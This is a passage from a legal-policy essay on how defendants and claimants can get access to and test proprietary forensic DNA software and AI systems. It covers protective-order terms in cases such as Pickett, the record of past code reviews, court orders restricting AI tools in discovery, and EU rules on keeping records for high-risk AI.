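They also argue that secrecy encourages vendors to build the wrong tools. The buyers are police laboratories, which serve prosecutors, and they are rewarded more directly for solving crimes than for avoiding false convictions. Adversarial testing in court is supposed to correct this, but it cannot if the defense never sees how the tool works. Ram (2018), in *Innovating Criminal Justice*, likewise concludes that secrecy isn't needed to produce well-designed tools.

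This is good evidence against assuming that disclosure would stop innovation, but it comes from one market and does not measure how disclosure affects investment. STRmix arrived after TrueAllele but became the favorite of the states that adopted such software later, even though TrueAllele's code was secret at the time, so neither being first nor keeping code secret is complete protection. The argument is weaker for a facial recognition company that also sells to shops or phone makers, because those customers don't care what judges admit as evidence and a rival could compete for them with a copied model.

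Courts remain divided over whether defendants should get access to TrueAllele's code. In April 2021 a federal court in Pennsylvania cited *Pickett* when it refused to cancel a subpoena for the code, and said that some access "with proper protections" was reasonable. That same year, appeals courts in New York and Florida upheld the use of TrueAllele evidence without requiring a review of the code. Siems and colleagues would go further than *Pickett* and drop protective orders in most cases about forensic tools. The judges who have ordered access to TrueAllele's code have insisted on protections, so a defendant who shows a need for the code still has to argue over the terms of access.

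## Writing a protective order that permits working tests

Cybergenetics offered to show Corey Pickett's expert the TrueAllele code before any court ordered it to, but the two sides never agreed on terms. Under the company's proposal, the expert could have looked at the program for years without learning how often it was wrong. A protective order written only to prevent leaks can have the same flaw.

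### The inspection agreement in *Pickett*

The New Jersey Appellate Division described the company's first offer in detail:

- The company would choose the time and place, and its representative would watch the expert, with video recording throughout.
- The expert would read the code on a stand-alone computer that accepted no storage devices, and could not bring in a phone or tablet.
- The expert could take notes only by hand, and would have to give them to the company.
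- Nobody with a commercial, research or employment interest in competing software could do the review.
- A breach would make the expert automatically liable for $1,000,000.

Pickett's expert, Nathaniel Adams, objected that he could not compile the code (turn it into a working program) or run it. A ban on email would also have stopped him from consulting specialists in biology and statistics. Handing over his notes would have shown the company, whose co-founder was the state's witness, what the defense was looking for.

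The company and the prosecutors later dropped some terms, including the surrender of notes and the large inspection fees. They kept the handwriting rule, the supervision and the automatic liability. The trial court postponed oral argument at least seven times while the lawyers tried and failed to agree.

Perlin, the co-founder, had estimated that reading the 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The appeals judges cited this estimate as a reason visual inspection would not be enough.

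Targeted testing leaves the expert much less code to read. Suppose the expert runs 900 DNA samples that resemble the one from the revolver, finds errors mainly in the smallest samples, and traces them to 3,000 lines of code. Reading those lines at Perlin's pace takes 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks. The testing time depends on the terms of access. If each run takes an hour, 900 runs take 20 weeks in a room open 45 hours a week, but less than five and a half weeks on a computer that runs day and night. Targeted testing can miss faults elsewhere in the code, but those are less likely to have affected Pickett's result.

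### Choosing the tests

Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, propose a method for choosing such tests. They argue that reading code can expose programming mistakes but reveals little about error rates unless the expert can also run the program. Validation studies do measure error rates, but on samples that the study's designer chose. The defense should therefore pick tests that resemble its own case, in three steps:

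1. Assemble test cases with known answers. For DNA software, these could come from published validation studies and a public database with several hundred mixed samples.
2. Choose several groups of cases that share important features with the evidence.
3. Choose a measure of performance and the result that counts as a failure, such as too high a rate of wrongly linking people to a sample.

For evidence containing a small amount of DNA from two people, one group might be two-person mixtures with a similar amount of DNA, and another might be two-person mixtures analyzed on the same make of laboratory equipment. Under the paper's rule, the tool passes only if it passes the check for every group. A group too small to give a reliable estimate counts as a failure.

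A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate on samples like the defendant's. If a tool makes 10 errors in 1,000 samples, its overall error rate is 1 percent. But if all 10 errors are among the 50 samples that resemble the defendant's, the rate relevant to his case is 20 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33 percent.

The method also lets the defense search for a bad result. Suppose a tool errs on 1 percent of samples of every kind, and an expert tests 20 separate groups of 50. The chance that at least one group will contain three or more errors, an observed error rate of at least 6 percent, is about one in four. To prevent unreasonable choices, Abebe and colleagues rely partly on the rule that evidence must be relevant, and they acknowledge that their method does not settle disputes about which tests are fair. An order can help by adopting the safeguard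 suggested for negotiated tests, which requires the expert to file the groups, the measure and the threshold with the court, under seal, before the first run.

### The clauses

The terms in the last column would protect most secrets and still let an expert work.

| Clause | Owner's concern | Tester's need | Workable middle term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees what | A rival learns the method | The affected party must understand the findings | Outside lawyers and named experts see everything; the affected party sees the results and their own data |
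| Expert approval | The expert works for a competitor | Someone who knows this kind of system | Exclude competitors' current staff; require specific objections within a week |
| Computer and room | Someone copies the files | Enough time, and privacy | An offline computer at a neutral office; a guard outside; programs may run overnight |
| Notes and printing | The expert copies the code piece by piece | Accurate evidence for a report | Typed notes on an encrypted computer; printing of what is reasonably necessary |
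| Compiling and running | A working copy escapes | Error rates, and the cause of a fault | Full use on the review computer; no copy of the program leaves |
| Test inputs | Harmful files, or queries that extract the model | Cases like the disputed one | A neutral technician scans the files; the owner sees them only with the expert's report |
| Analysis tools | Software that sends data out | Tools suited to the question | Any tool that works offline, installed within days of a request |
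| Filing under seal | Secrets enter the public record | The judge must see the evidence | Seal specific passages; file a public version with the results |
| Return of material | Copies survive the case | A retest on appeal | Return it after the last appeal; the owner keeps the tested version until then |
| Publication | A report reveals the method | Other people need the findings | Publish results after a short review limited to listed secrets |
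| Penalties | A breach costs the expert little | No ruinous liability for an accident | Contempt of court, and proven losses from deliberate or reckless disclosure |

### People, rooms and paper

Many orders start from a court's template. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information* has a "confidential" level, a stricter "attorneys' eyes only" level and an optional level for source code. The owner must label only the parts that qualify and may not label material en masse. If the other side challenges a label, the owner generally has 21 days to ask the court to keep it and must prove the label is justified. A tester can use this procedure to get the label removed from error rates that the owner marked secret along with the code.

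Labels also affect what the expert's own client can read. According to DisputeSoft's *Source Code Protective Orders, From the Perspective of a Source Code Examiner*, a party may receive only a redacted version of its own expert's report. A defendant who received only the redacted version could not read the full explanation of why the evidence against him was unreliable. The expert should therefore write a version for the client that describes the fault without quoting the code.

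The California template excludes experts who have ever worked for a party or its competitor, which could rule out many of the people best able to examine a leading AI model. The "research interest" clause in *Pickett* could have excluded academics who study DNA software. An owner should have to give a concrete reason for rejecting an expert. Courts have demanded more than a general fear of leaks in a related setting. *Managing source code discovery in patent and high tech intellectual property litigation* (Royka and Zuziak, 2025) reports that the chipmaker Micron tried to avoid giving source code to lawyers for Yangtze Memory, a Chinese state-owned rival. A federal appeals court refused to block the order to hand it over because Micron had only a "suspicion" that the code would end up in the wrong hands.

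A secure room is a reasonable way to reduce the risk of copying. Futurism reports that authors suing OpenAI agreed to have their representatives view its training data in a room at the company's headquarters, on a computer with no internet access. A guard can check for phones at the door, but the owner does not need to watch the expert's screen or record each search, which would reveal the other side's strategy.

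Requiring handwritten notes is a poor safeguard because it slows honest reviewers and makes errors likely in code, where one wrong character can change the meaning. In a patent case described in eDiscovery Law's *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*, the court had reviewers take notes on an encrypted computer that Apple supplied. It also banned phones, but Apple promised a landline. The same arrangement would have met Adams's objection to handwriting, as long as Cybergenetics could not read what he typed.

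Fixed limits on printing code can also hinder testing. Apple proposed treating more than 30 printed pages as presumptively excessive, with a total cap of 250 pages or 10 percent of the code, whichever was greater. The court called the numbers arbitrary and allowed whatever printing was "reasonably necessary", according to eDiscovery Law's *Farstone Tech., Inc. v. Apple, Inc* (2014). Even without fixed limits, DisputeSoft warns, an owner that reviews each printout can infer the other side's argument, so experts have a reason to delay printing until the last moment. A neutral person could review the printouts instead.

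DisputeSoft's *Source Code Protective Orders* cites a looser order that lets experts keep copies of the code at their own offices under a duty of confidentiality. This arrangement could suit an old scoring program, but the owner of a valuable model's weights has good reason to refuse it.

### What the review computer must contain

The California template's definition of source code covers computer code, comments, revision histories and formulas, but does not mention model weights. An owner could hand over everything in that definition and still withhold what a trained model has learned. An order for an AI system should therefore list each item:

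1. The weights of the version that made the disputed decision.
2. The configuration, including cut-offs, filters and hidden instructions.
3. The version history, with dates and the reason for each change.
4. A working environment, meaning the software libraries, settings and hardware that the system needs to run.

The owner should then prove that the copy works by reproducing the disputed result. If Tybear Miles's expert gets to test the face search in his case, the first step should be to submit the same photograph to the same version of the software, searching the same database. If the ten candidates or their order differ, the test setup does not match what the police used. Some programs give different answers on repeated runs, as Pickett's lawyers said of TrueAllele. For those, the owner should repeat the original run many times and show that the disputed result falls within the normal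 range.

Cybergenetics said that people could already test TrueAllele online without buying it. Online testing can measure error rates, but the company would control the computer and might see the test inputs. An expert who found a fault could not trace it through the code. The best arrangement gives the expert the running program and its source code on the same machine.

Experts also need a working environment to inspect training data. The *Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) in a case involving Microsoft required the company to provide its data as it ordinarily kept them, on a secured laptop in a secure room. That prevents the owner from rearranging the data, but it does not guarantee that an expert can search them. News publishers suing OpenAI told a court in 2024 that repeated technical problems had prevented them from searching the company's training datasets effectively. An order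 should let the expert try the setup before any deadline starts, and extend the deadline for each day the setup fails.

### Analysis tools and AI

In *Outdated Protective Orders are Impeding Software Code Analysis* (July 2026), Zeidman complained that parties with weak cases use technologically outdated orders to gain an unfair advantage. Zeidman is an expert witness with an interest in easier reviews. The article concerns copyright and trade secret suits, but the same terms would obstruct an expert looking for errors in a criminal case.

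DisputeSoft notes that lawyers often agree on a list of permitted tools without asking the expert who will use them, and that an owner may produce code inside version-control files (which store each past version) when the review computer lacks the program needed to open them. It also cites *Apple v. Samsung*, where the court would not let Apple take away printed output from a program that lists the differences between two files, because the output contained code. An expert checking whether an update introduced an error needs that kind of comparison.

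Peter Fry, who reviews source code, replied to Zeidman that the code had stayed secure every time, whether he worked in an offline room, by remote desktop or with securely transferred files. One reviewer's experience is not enough to estimate how often leaks occur. Fry also pointed out that capable AI coding models can now run on a local computer. An expert could use one to search 170,000 lines for suspicious passages and then check them by hand, without sending the code to anyone.

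Many recent orders restrict such tools. *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language* (Bush, 2026) compares several of them, and EDRM (2026) describes a later one from a criminal case, *U.S. v. Hoskins*.

| Order | Main rule on AI tools | Difficulty for a tester |
|---|---|---|
| *Fiorito* (July 2025) | No confidential data in any generative AI platform | It bans secure tools as well |
| *Jeffries* (March 2026) | Notice to the other side, a secure environment, and deletion afterward | The other side learns which tool the expert uses and can object |
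| *Morgan* (March 2026) | A contract must stop the provider from training on the data or sharing them unnecessarily, and must allow deletion | Most cheap tools do not qualify |
| *Hoskins* (May 2026) | Written notice to the government, which must acknowledge it, and a promise to protect and delete the data | The prosecution learns which tool the defense uses |

The owner's concern is sound because a public AI service may keep whatever a user uploads, and retrieving or deleting the data can then be virtually impossible (Boehning and Toal, *Court Extends Protective Order’s AI Restrictions to All Discovery Materials*, 2026). The *Jeffries* court extended its ban on public AI tools to non-confidential material as well. However, *Jeffries* and *Morgan* do not prohibit the use of AI in litigation generally (Bloomberg Government, *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk*,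 2026).

The burden is greatest for people with little money. In *Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026), a man without a lawyer sued his former employer for discrimination. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado acknowledged that its clause would bar "most, if not all, mainstream low-to-no-cost AI" from processing confidential information and disadvantage people representing themselves. It strongly cautioned both sides against labeling too much material confidential.

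These clauses can cause a further problem when the evidence is an AI system. The *Hoskins* order defines an AI tool as "any automated system that uses statistical modeling, machine learning, or similar techniques" to turn inputs into outputs, recommendations or predictions. In an order about a face-matching model, the same definition could cover the expert's statistics program and even the model under test. The *Morgan* clause could also bar a model that runs offline, because there may be no provider contract with the required promises. An order should expressly allow the system under test and any tool that keeps all data on the review computer. A sample clause from the law firm Nelson Mullins already allows self-hosted AI tools that meet certain security conditions.

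A party that wants different terms should explain why the usual ones would prevent its test. In May 2026, the defendants in *Litton v. Roblox*, a group of lawsuits over alleged harms from video games, asked for a clause on AI tools. According to EDRM, the judge treated the California template as presumptively reasonable and rejected the clause because the judge's standing order already addressed AI. An expert's declaration that the template omits weights, or that a necessary tool is missing, would give a court a more specific reason to depart from the template.

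### Using the evidence in court

Protection can also fail in the courtroom. *When Trade Secrets Meet Public Record* (Murray, 2026) describes a suit in which WorldVue, a hotel technology company, accused its competitor Enseo of taking customer lists and contract data. WorldVue had won a temporary restraining order, but at a hearing on February 17, 2026, its lawyers introduced a spreadsheet that they said contained trade secrets, without first asking the judge to seal the courtroom.

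The lawyers withdrew the spreadsheet when they noticed the problem, but that left WorldVue without its evidence. The judge ended the restraining order and entered judgment against WorldVue, which appealed the same day. WorldVue may also have to argue that the information is still secret, because a court is unlikely to regard showing it in open court as a reasonable step to protect it. WorldVue's own lawyers exposed the information, but an expert's lawyer could make the same mistake by showing code on a courtroom screen.

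A protective order alone does not usually keep material secret once it is filed in court or used at trial. Under the California template, the order does not entitle anyone to file material under seal, and use at trial needs a separate agreement or order. Murray reports that judges are increasingly skeptical of secrecy. In January 2026, a New Jersey federal court refused a blanket request to seal a set of patent briefs, a future ruling and any hearing transcript, even though both sides wanted it.

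Narrow requests for secrecy are easier to justify. The party using the material should warn the owner at least a week before a hearing, so that the owner can ask the judge to protect particular lines or values. The expert can put those in a sealed appendix and publicly describe the test, the error rate and the effect on the case. If the judge has to close the courtroom, the closure should last only while the code is on display. DisputeSoft recounts a colleague's report of a patent trial in which the court removed spectators whenever anyone displayed the source code, although the code came from open-source Linux with some changes by Google.

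### Penalties and findings that stay in one case

Owners need a penalty that deters leaks, but the one proposed in *Pickett* would have discouraged experts from reviewing the software. The prosecutors wanted the $1,000,000 penalty to apply even to negligent handling, and wanted the defense to carry $3,000,000 of insurance and accept lawsuits in Pennsylvania. The appeals court found no case with terms that rigid. It noted that the California court's template imposes no financial liability, although that court handles some of the world's most valuable patent disputes. The defense had proposed civil and criminal sanctions for willful violations, and the appeals court found this proposal reasonable. An owner can fairly object that punishing a leaker does not repay its losses, so the order can also impose liability for losses that the owner proves.

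A protective order usually does the most harm to people outside the case. The California template allows a party to use protected material only for "prosecuting, defending, or attempting to settle this litigation". The restriction also covers summaries of the material and continues after the case ends. Under terms like these, if Pickett's expert found a fault in TrueAllele, his lawyers might be unable to warn another defendant convicted on evidence from the same version. A company could also settle a civil suit before the findings reached a public hearing.

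Unless the protective order lets experts share results across cases, each court sees only the weak evidence from its own case and can miss a pattern that the combined results would reveal. If an expert finds one error in 50 tests, the 95 percent interval for the error rate runs from less than half a percent to about 10 percent. If ten experts each get that result on comparable tests of the same version, their combined 10 errors in 500 tests narrow the interval to about 1.1 to 3.6 percent.

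A better order would leave error rates, version numbers and plain descriptions of faults unprotected. It would let lawyers in other cases about the same system receive the full report after signing the same confidentiality promise. In criminal cases, the order should also state that it does not limit prosecutors' duty to disclose evidence that favors other defendants.

A tester should ask for a clause that allows test results to be shared before the first inspection, because an owner that has seen a damaging result has much more reason to refuse. U.S. Courts' *Caselaw Study of Discovery Protective Orders* supports the request by listing public health and safety, and the importance of a case to the public, among the factors that federal courts have considered. Owners will object that each new reader adds a risk of leaks, and that a fault in one version may be absent from the next. These concerns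 justify keeping a list of recipients and naming the version in every report, but they don't justify hiding an error rate.

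## What court-ordered reviews have found

Code reviews have a mixed record of exposing faults. The judges who gave Corey Pickett access to TrueAllele's code cited earlier reviews of a breathalyzer and two other DNA programs as proof that opening the code exposes faults. They were right about one of the DNA programs, New York's Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), but probably wrong about how a fault in the other, STRmix, came to light. The reviews of TrueAllele itself have produced no public finding of a fault.

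| System and case | Who looked, and at what | Reported result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcotest breathalyzer, *State v. Chun* | Independent reviewers; source code | Coding errors | The court accepted the device, with corrections |
| FST, *United States v. Johnson* | A defense expert; source code under a protective order | A function that nobody had disclosed, and coding errors | New York stopped using FST; the judge made the code public |
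| STRmix, *State v. Fair* | The same expert; source code under a protective order | Disputed, and mostly secret | The developer denies that any review found a fault |
| STRmix, *State v. Caneiro* | The same expert, for three days; source code he could not run | No specific fault | The judge admitted the evidence |
| TrueAllele, *United States v. Ellis* | Defense experts; source code on one computer, a working program on another | No fault made public | The defendant pleaded guilty |
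| TrueAllele, *State v. Pickett* | Protective order issued in March 2021 | No published result | Prosecutors sought to appeal |

### Alcotest and FST

During *State v. Chun*, which the New Jersey Supreme Court decided in 2008, Draeger had to disclose the code of its Alcotest 7110 breathalyzer. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division, the review revealed significant errors. Defense lawyers who filed a brief in *Pickett* identified two errors that affected how prosecutors had used the results. The Supreme Court still accepted the device as generally reliable, provided the state made corrections.

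The review of FST is better evidence for code review. New York City's medical examiner developed the program, and prosecutors relied on it in thousands of cases. In 2016 a federal judge gave the defense in *United States v. Johnson* access to the code, and Nathaniel Adams, later Pickett's expert, examined it. The nonprofit Upturn told the New Jersey judges that he found coding errors and that the program did not carry out the method described in its validation studies. EFF, a digital rights group, describes an undisclosed function that could bias results against a defendant. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) quotes a finding that the flaw "tend[ed] to overestimate the likelihood of guilt".

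Adams and colleagues later measured the effect of changes the laboratory made to FST after validating it. The validation study could not have detected those changes. Repeating it on the new version might have, but only if someone knew that FST had changed.

### The dispute over STRmix

The New Jersey judges wrote that in 2015, after STRmix's developer had to reveal its code, analysts found errors that had produced misleading results. The developer published a rebuttal thirteen days after the ruling (STRmix, 2021). It said that laboratory analysts in Queensland, Australia, had noticed the fault while using the program, and that a review of more than 20,000 cases in South Australia and New Zealand found that the fault had occurred in only 22. The Queensland laboratory amended 24 statements, all before the cases reached court. The developer called the changes minor and said that some of the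 new statements gave the same figure as before because Australian laboratories cap the number they report.

The developer has an obvious interest in this account, but part of it held up at a court hearing. Mats Heimdahl, a software engineer who had told the *Pickett* court about the Queensland fault, testified for the defense in a later New Jersey murder case, *State v. Caneiro*. Judge Marc Lemieux (2025) found that Heimdahl had relied on newspaper reports and that cross-examination had proved his account inaccurate. The *Pickett* judges were therefore probably wrong about who found the fault. The claim that the changes were minor still rests mainly on the developer's word.

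According to the rebuttal, the developer knew by 2021 of 14 faults in versions it had released. Three were found because someone noticed odd results while using the program. Users and the developer's own staff found the other 11 by calculating intermediate steps separately and comparing the answers. Outside experts had inspected the code three times, and the developer concedes that some of the faults were already there when they looked. The developer presents this as evidence against code review, and it is evidence against at least the kind of review those experts were allowed to do.

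What Adams learned from STRmix's code is harder to establish. A judge in Washington State wrote that Adams had identified issues that "negatively affected the functioning of the software". The developer replies that Adams testified only that he had learned important things about how the program worked. A protective order prevented him from saying what they were.

Adams examined STRmix again for *Caneiro*. He spent three days with the code in November 2022 but could not build a working copy, partly because he lacked a license file. Lemieux criticized him for not telling the developer's team or the court, which learned of the problem from his report eight months later. Adams said he had asked the developer's lawyers for help, but documents said to come from those lawyers contradict this. Another defense expert had trouble with a later version and got it working after contacting the developer.

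Adams also suggested that he knew of serious flaws from earlier reviews but could not describe them because of secrecy agreements. Lemieux gave Adams's opinions minimal weight and admitted the STRmix evidence. If the earlier orders had let Adams repeat his findings under seal in other cases, the judge could have tested them.

### How the TrueAllele reviews ended

No result of the *Pickett* review seems to be public. *TrueAllele Source Code*, Cybergenetics' list of disputes over its code, records a protective order in the case on March 1, 2021, and a request for leave to appeal three weeks later, but nothing after that. It also gives no outcome for *Commonwealth v. Watson*, a Virginia case in which a judge compelled production of the code in 2019 and issued a protective order the next year.

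In *United States v. Ellis* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania ordered disclosure of Cybergenetics's code, although the company was unwilling to provide it. The order as written was broad, covering the version used in the case, all the software it depended on, engineering documents, and records of bugs and unexpected results.

Matthews (2022), one of the reviewers, writes in *Litigating DNA Software Panel* that the experts received two computers. One had a working copy of TrueAllele whose internals they could not see. The other had the source code, but it lacked some files and supporting software, the folder structure, and instructions for building the program. Matthews compares the first to a running car with the hood locked and the second to a heap of its parts. A prosecution expert agreed that nobody could tell from this material which functions had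 processed Ellis's data.

Ellis pleaded guilty, so no court ruled on what the experts had found. One of them later testified for Hunter Anderson, whom TrueAllele had linked to a gun. Writing for a federal appeals court in *United States v. Anderson*, Judge Emil Bove (2026) noted that this expert had identified no specific fault from the *Ellis* review. The *Ellis* protective order limited what the expert could say, and Anderson had not asked for relief from it.

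This is evidence against a large, obvious error in TrueAllele, but weak evidence against a subtle one. The experts could not trace Ellis's data through the code, which was the test they most wanted to run.

### Validation or code review

Cybergenetics argues that testing a program is better than reading its code. In Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* (2026), its founder, Mark Perlin, asks why anyone would "read source code for 10 years" when they could test the software on data. Testing measures how often the answer is wrong, whatever the cause, which is what matters to a defendant. Code review can find hundreds of defects that never change a result. *Declaration of Dr. Mats Heimdahl and Dr. Jeanna Matthews* (2020), submitted to the *Ellis* court, describes flaws in TrueAllele as virtually certain, citing an average of six per thousand lines of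 code. At that rate its 170,000 lines would contain about 1,000 flaws, but nobody has connected the average to an actual wrong result.

The appeals court in *Anderson* accepted the company's argument. The defense had access to a computer running TrueAllele, a log of changes to the code and about 27,000 DNA profiles from a university laboratory. Perlin says the defense tested nothing. Bove held that the government did not have to disclose the code to show that the method was reliable, and added that a reliability hearing is not a way to obtain evidence. A defendant in that circuit who wants the code now has a better chance under the ordinary disclosure rules.

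The court's reasoning about the error rate is weaker than it looks. Bove accepted an error rate of one in 146 trillion for Anderson's result. The trial judge, Matthew Brann, had refused to treat that number as an error rate for the program, explaining that it concerns one match in one case and that TrueAllele calculates it (*United States v. Anderson*, 2023). A fault that distorted the match could distort this figure too.

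Bove also wrote that five other programs had produced likelihood ratios "similar" to TrueAllele's 11.5 trillion. Perlin's own article lists them as 1,710, 2,300, 111 million, 2.56 trillion and 17.2 trillion. All five point toward Anderson, and Perlin calls the two highest-scoring programs the most powerful. But the highest result is about ten billion times the lowest, so the comparison could reveal only an enormous error.

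The main reply to the vendors is that validation covers only the conditions tested. Brann relied on a 2014 study in which Perlin and Virginia's forensic laboratory compared 100 genotypes that TrueAllele had inferred from casework with those of 10,000 unrelated people. The reported false-match rate across these million comparisons was 0.005 percent, which is good evidence that strangers seldom match. But TrueAllele inferred only 100 genotypes, and a fault in that step might appear only with an unusual sample.

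Suppose TrueAllele had a fault as rare as the one in STRmix, which occurred in 22 of 20,000 cases, or about 1 in 900. The chance that none of 100 randomly chosen samples would trigger it is about 90 percent (0.9989¹⁰⁰), however many strangers the study compared them with. A study would need roughly 2,700 samples for a 95 percent chance of including at least one that triggered the fault. Someone would also have to notice that the answer was wrong, which is difficult when nobody knows the true likelihood ratio. An expert who spotted the faulty rule in the code could build a sample to trigger it, or check whether the defendant's sample had triggered it.

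Defendants can also challenge a result without seeing any code, by arguing that the evidence falls outside the range for which the program was validated. Criminal Legal News' *Probabilistic Genotyping on Trial* describes *United States v. Ortiz* (2024), in which STRmix linked a man to a gun with a likelihood ratio of 540 million. The developer had validated the program for DNA mixtures of up to five people, and the police analyst judged that the sample contained DNA from five. A defense expert showed good reason to think there were six or more, and the court excluded the result.

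The same approach failed in *Caneiro*. The defense brief, *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (Lerer, 2025), says that one laboratory's validation included no mixture in which the smallest contributor supplied less than 5 percent of the DNA, and that it did not test the effect of close relatives in a mixture, which was a possibility in that case. Lemieux found that all of the samples were within STRmix's capabilities. The brief also concedes that a defendant's review of the code does not guarantee that the software is free of flaws.

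The STRmix record suggests that recalculating a program's intermediate steps is a better method than reading its code or running more samples. Most of the known faults were found this way, and an outside expert could do the same with the defendant's own data. The expert would need a working program whose internal values they can see, which neither the experts in *Ellis* nor Adams in *Caneiro* ever had.

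### Whether reviews leak secrets

There appears to be no public record of a leak from any of these reviews. FST's code is public because ProPublica persuaded the judge to release it. In 2021, after three inspections, STRmix's developer was still offering its code to defense experts under a confidentiality agreement. A leak by one of them would have given it reason to stop. Perlin wrote in 2026 that defense experts had inspected TrueAllele's code for a week in another case. He objected to giving them more access but did not allege a leak. Adams stayed silent about his earlier reviews even though this damaged his credibility with Lemieux, which is more direct evidence that the orders work.

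This is still weak evidence, because a company may not notice a leak and has little reason to publicize one. The sample is also small, with only about eight inspections described here. Even if none of them led to a leak, a true leak rate as high as 31 percent would produce eight clean reviews in a row about one time in twenty. Adams also carried out several of the inspections, so the record partly reflects one careful person's habits.

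### What carries over to trained models

As with FST, a company that updates an AI model after testing it has validated a different version from the one that made the decision, and such updates can be frequent. The lesson of *Ortiz* also applies to AI systems, because if a face recognition company tested its system on well-lit, front-facing photographs, its error rate is a poor guide to how the system performs on a blurred image from a street camera.

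Reading source code will usually reveal less about a trained model than about TrueAllele, because what the model learned is in its weights. Matthews points out that even conventional programs can fail because of the data they rely on. If an app recommends a restaurant hundreds of miles away, the mistake may be in its list of restaurants.

Recalculating intermediate steps is also less useful, because it can confirm that a computer multiplied the weights correctly but not that the model learned the right thing. But testers often know the right answer, which DNA analysts do not. They can collect photographs of people whose identities are certain and count the false matches. Outcome testing is therefore more informative for face recognition than for DNA software, which weakens the *Pickett* judges' main reason for turning to the code.

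The record of leaks in these reviews is a poor guide to the risk for trained models. An expert who memorized a page of TrueAllele's code could not rebuild the program from it, but someone who copied a model's weights would have the expensive part of the product. Most of these reviews also concerned forensic software with a small market, so a thief would have had few buyers, while the weights of a leading AI model would attract many more.

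## Records a company must keep and produce in a dispute

Experts often examine a system for a court years after the disputed decision, when the company may have replaced the model. Some laws therefore require companies to create or keep records while they build and run a system. The records stay confidential until a dispute gives someone the right to see them. The company risks less than it would under a publication rule, because most systems never end up in court. The tester gets evidence from the time of the decision, usually written before the company knew which facts would matter.

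In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies to create the records, and the new Product Liability Directive gives injured people a way to demand them.

### What the AI Act makes companies write down

The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) to prepare technical documentation before putting the system on the market. The system must also record events automatically while it runs.

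| Record | What it contains | Who keeps it | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Design and version, training data, dated and signed test reports, accuracy for particular groups | The provider | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| Logs | Events recorded during use | The provider and the organization using the system, each for the logs it controls | Six months, unless other law sets a different period |

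The signed test reports are valuable to a tester because they name a version and a date, which makes it hard for a company to pass off a later test as an earlier one. The logs are more likely to be gone by the time of a dispute, because a six-month retention period is short for someone who has to recover from an injury, find a lawyer and work out that software was involved.

The AI Act gives regulators access to these records but gives affected parties no general right to read them. The EU has also postponed the duties to create them until December 2, 2027 for hiring tools and other stand-alone systems. The new liability rules start on December 9, 2026, so for almost a year claimants will be able to demand records that the AI Act does not yet require anyone to create.

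### A right to evidence after an injury

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it counts software as a product. (It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.) The claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Articles 9 and 10 help a claimant who cannot see inside the product:

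1. The claimant sues and presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court requires the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, but only what is necessary and proportionate.
3. In deciding what is proportionate, the court considers trade secrets and the interests of third parties. It can order measures to keep a secret confidential during and after the case.
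4. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The defendant can try to prove otherwise.

The first step is easier than showing a particularized need, as Corey Pickett had to do in New Jersey, because a claimant has to support the claim but doesn't have to explain what an unseen document might contain. At the second step, though, a defendant can partly reopen the question of need by arguing that a request for source code is disproportionate when test results would be enough.

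A claimant who receives a million lines of log entries may not be able to make sense of them, so the court can order the defendant to present evidence in an easily understandable form if the cost is proportionate. If the claimant still finds it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a causal link or both, for instance because the technology is so complex, the court must presume whichever of these the claimant shows to be likely.

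The directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data that people do not use professionally. A rejected job applicant or a refused borrower usually suffers none of these. Neither the Houston teachers nor CK, the customer refused a phone contract in Austria, could have relied on it.

### A claim worked through

Suppose a company starts selling triage software to European hospitals in January 2028. The AI Act classifies emergency patient triage as high-risk, so the company must keep the documentation and logs. In March, a 52-year-old woman arrives at a hospital with nausea and jaw pain. The software puts her in the non-urgent queue, she waits four hours, and a heart attack permanently damages her heart.

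A patient sues the company that makes a hospital's triage software. Her hospital file shows the symptoms the nurse entered, the priority the software gave her and how long she waited. A cardiologist writes that those symptoms called for an immediate heart tracing. The file and the cardiologist's opinion should together make her claim plausible.

Her lawyer asks for the software version, the log of her case, the test results for heart attacks in women and men, and any complaints from other hospitals about missed heart attacks. The lawyer does not ask for the model's weights, because the test results are more direct evidence and the company will find it harder to object that the request is disproportionate. The company objects that the full test reports would show competitors how it builds its tests. The court lets her lawyer and a named expert read the full reports, and gives her a version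 without the methods.

What happens next depends on the company:

| What the company does | What follows |
|---|---|
| It discloses reports showing that the software missed 9 of 60 heart attacks in women and 6 of 150 in men | She has direct evidence of a defect |
| It refuses to disclose the reports | The court presumes a defect |
| It discloses everything, but nobody can explain the low priority | The court presumes a defect if proving one is excessively difficult and she shows that one is likely |
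| It proves that the nurse left out the jaw pain | It may defeat the claim, depending on whether the software should have coped with the omission |

In the first case, the software missed 15 percent of women's heart attacks and 4 percent of men's. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 21 percentage points, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. In the second case, the patient still needs to establish a causal link. The court can presume that too, because delayed treatment of a heart attack typically causes this kind of damage. The company could answer that her heart would have suffered the same damage without the delay.

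The log is the weakest part of her case. The hospital may have the only copy, and Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, but the log may be gone by September. If someone lawfully deleted it before she asked for it, the directive does not clearly treat the loss as a failure to disclose. Her lawyer should write to both the hospital and the company within weeks.

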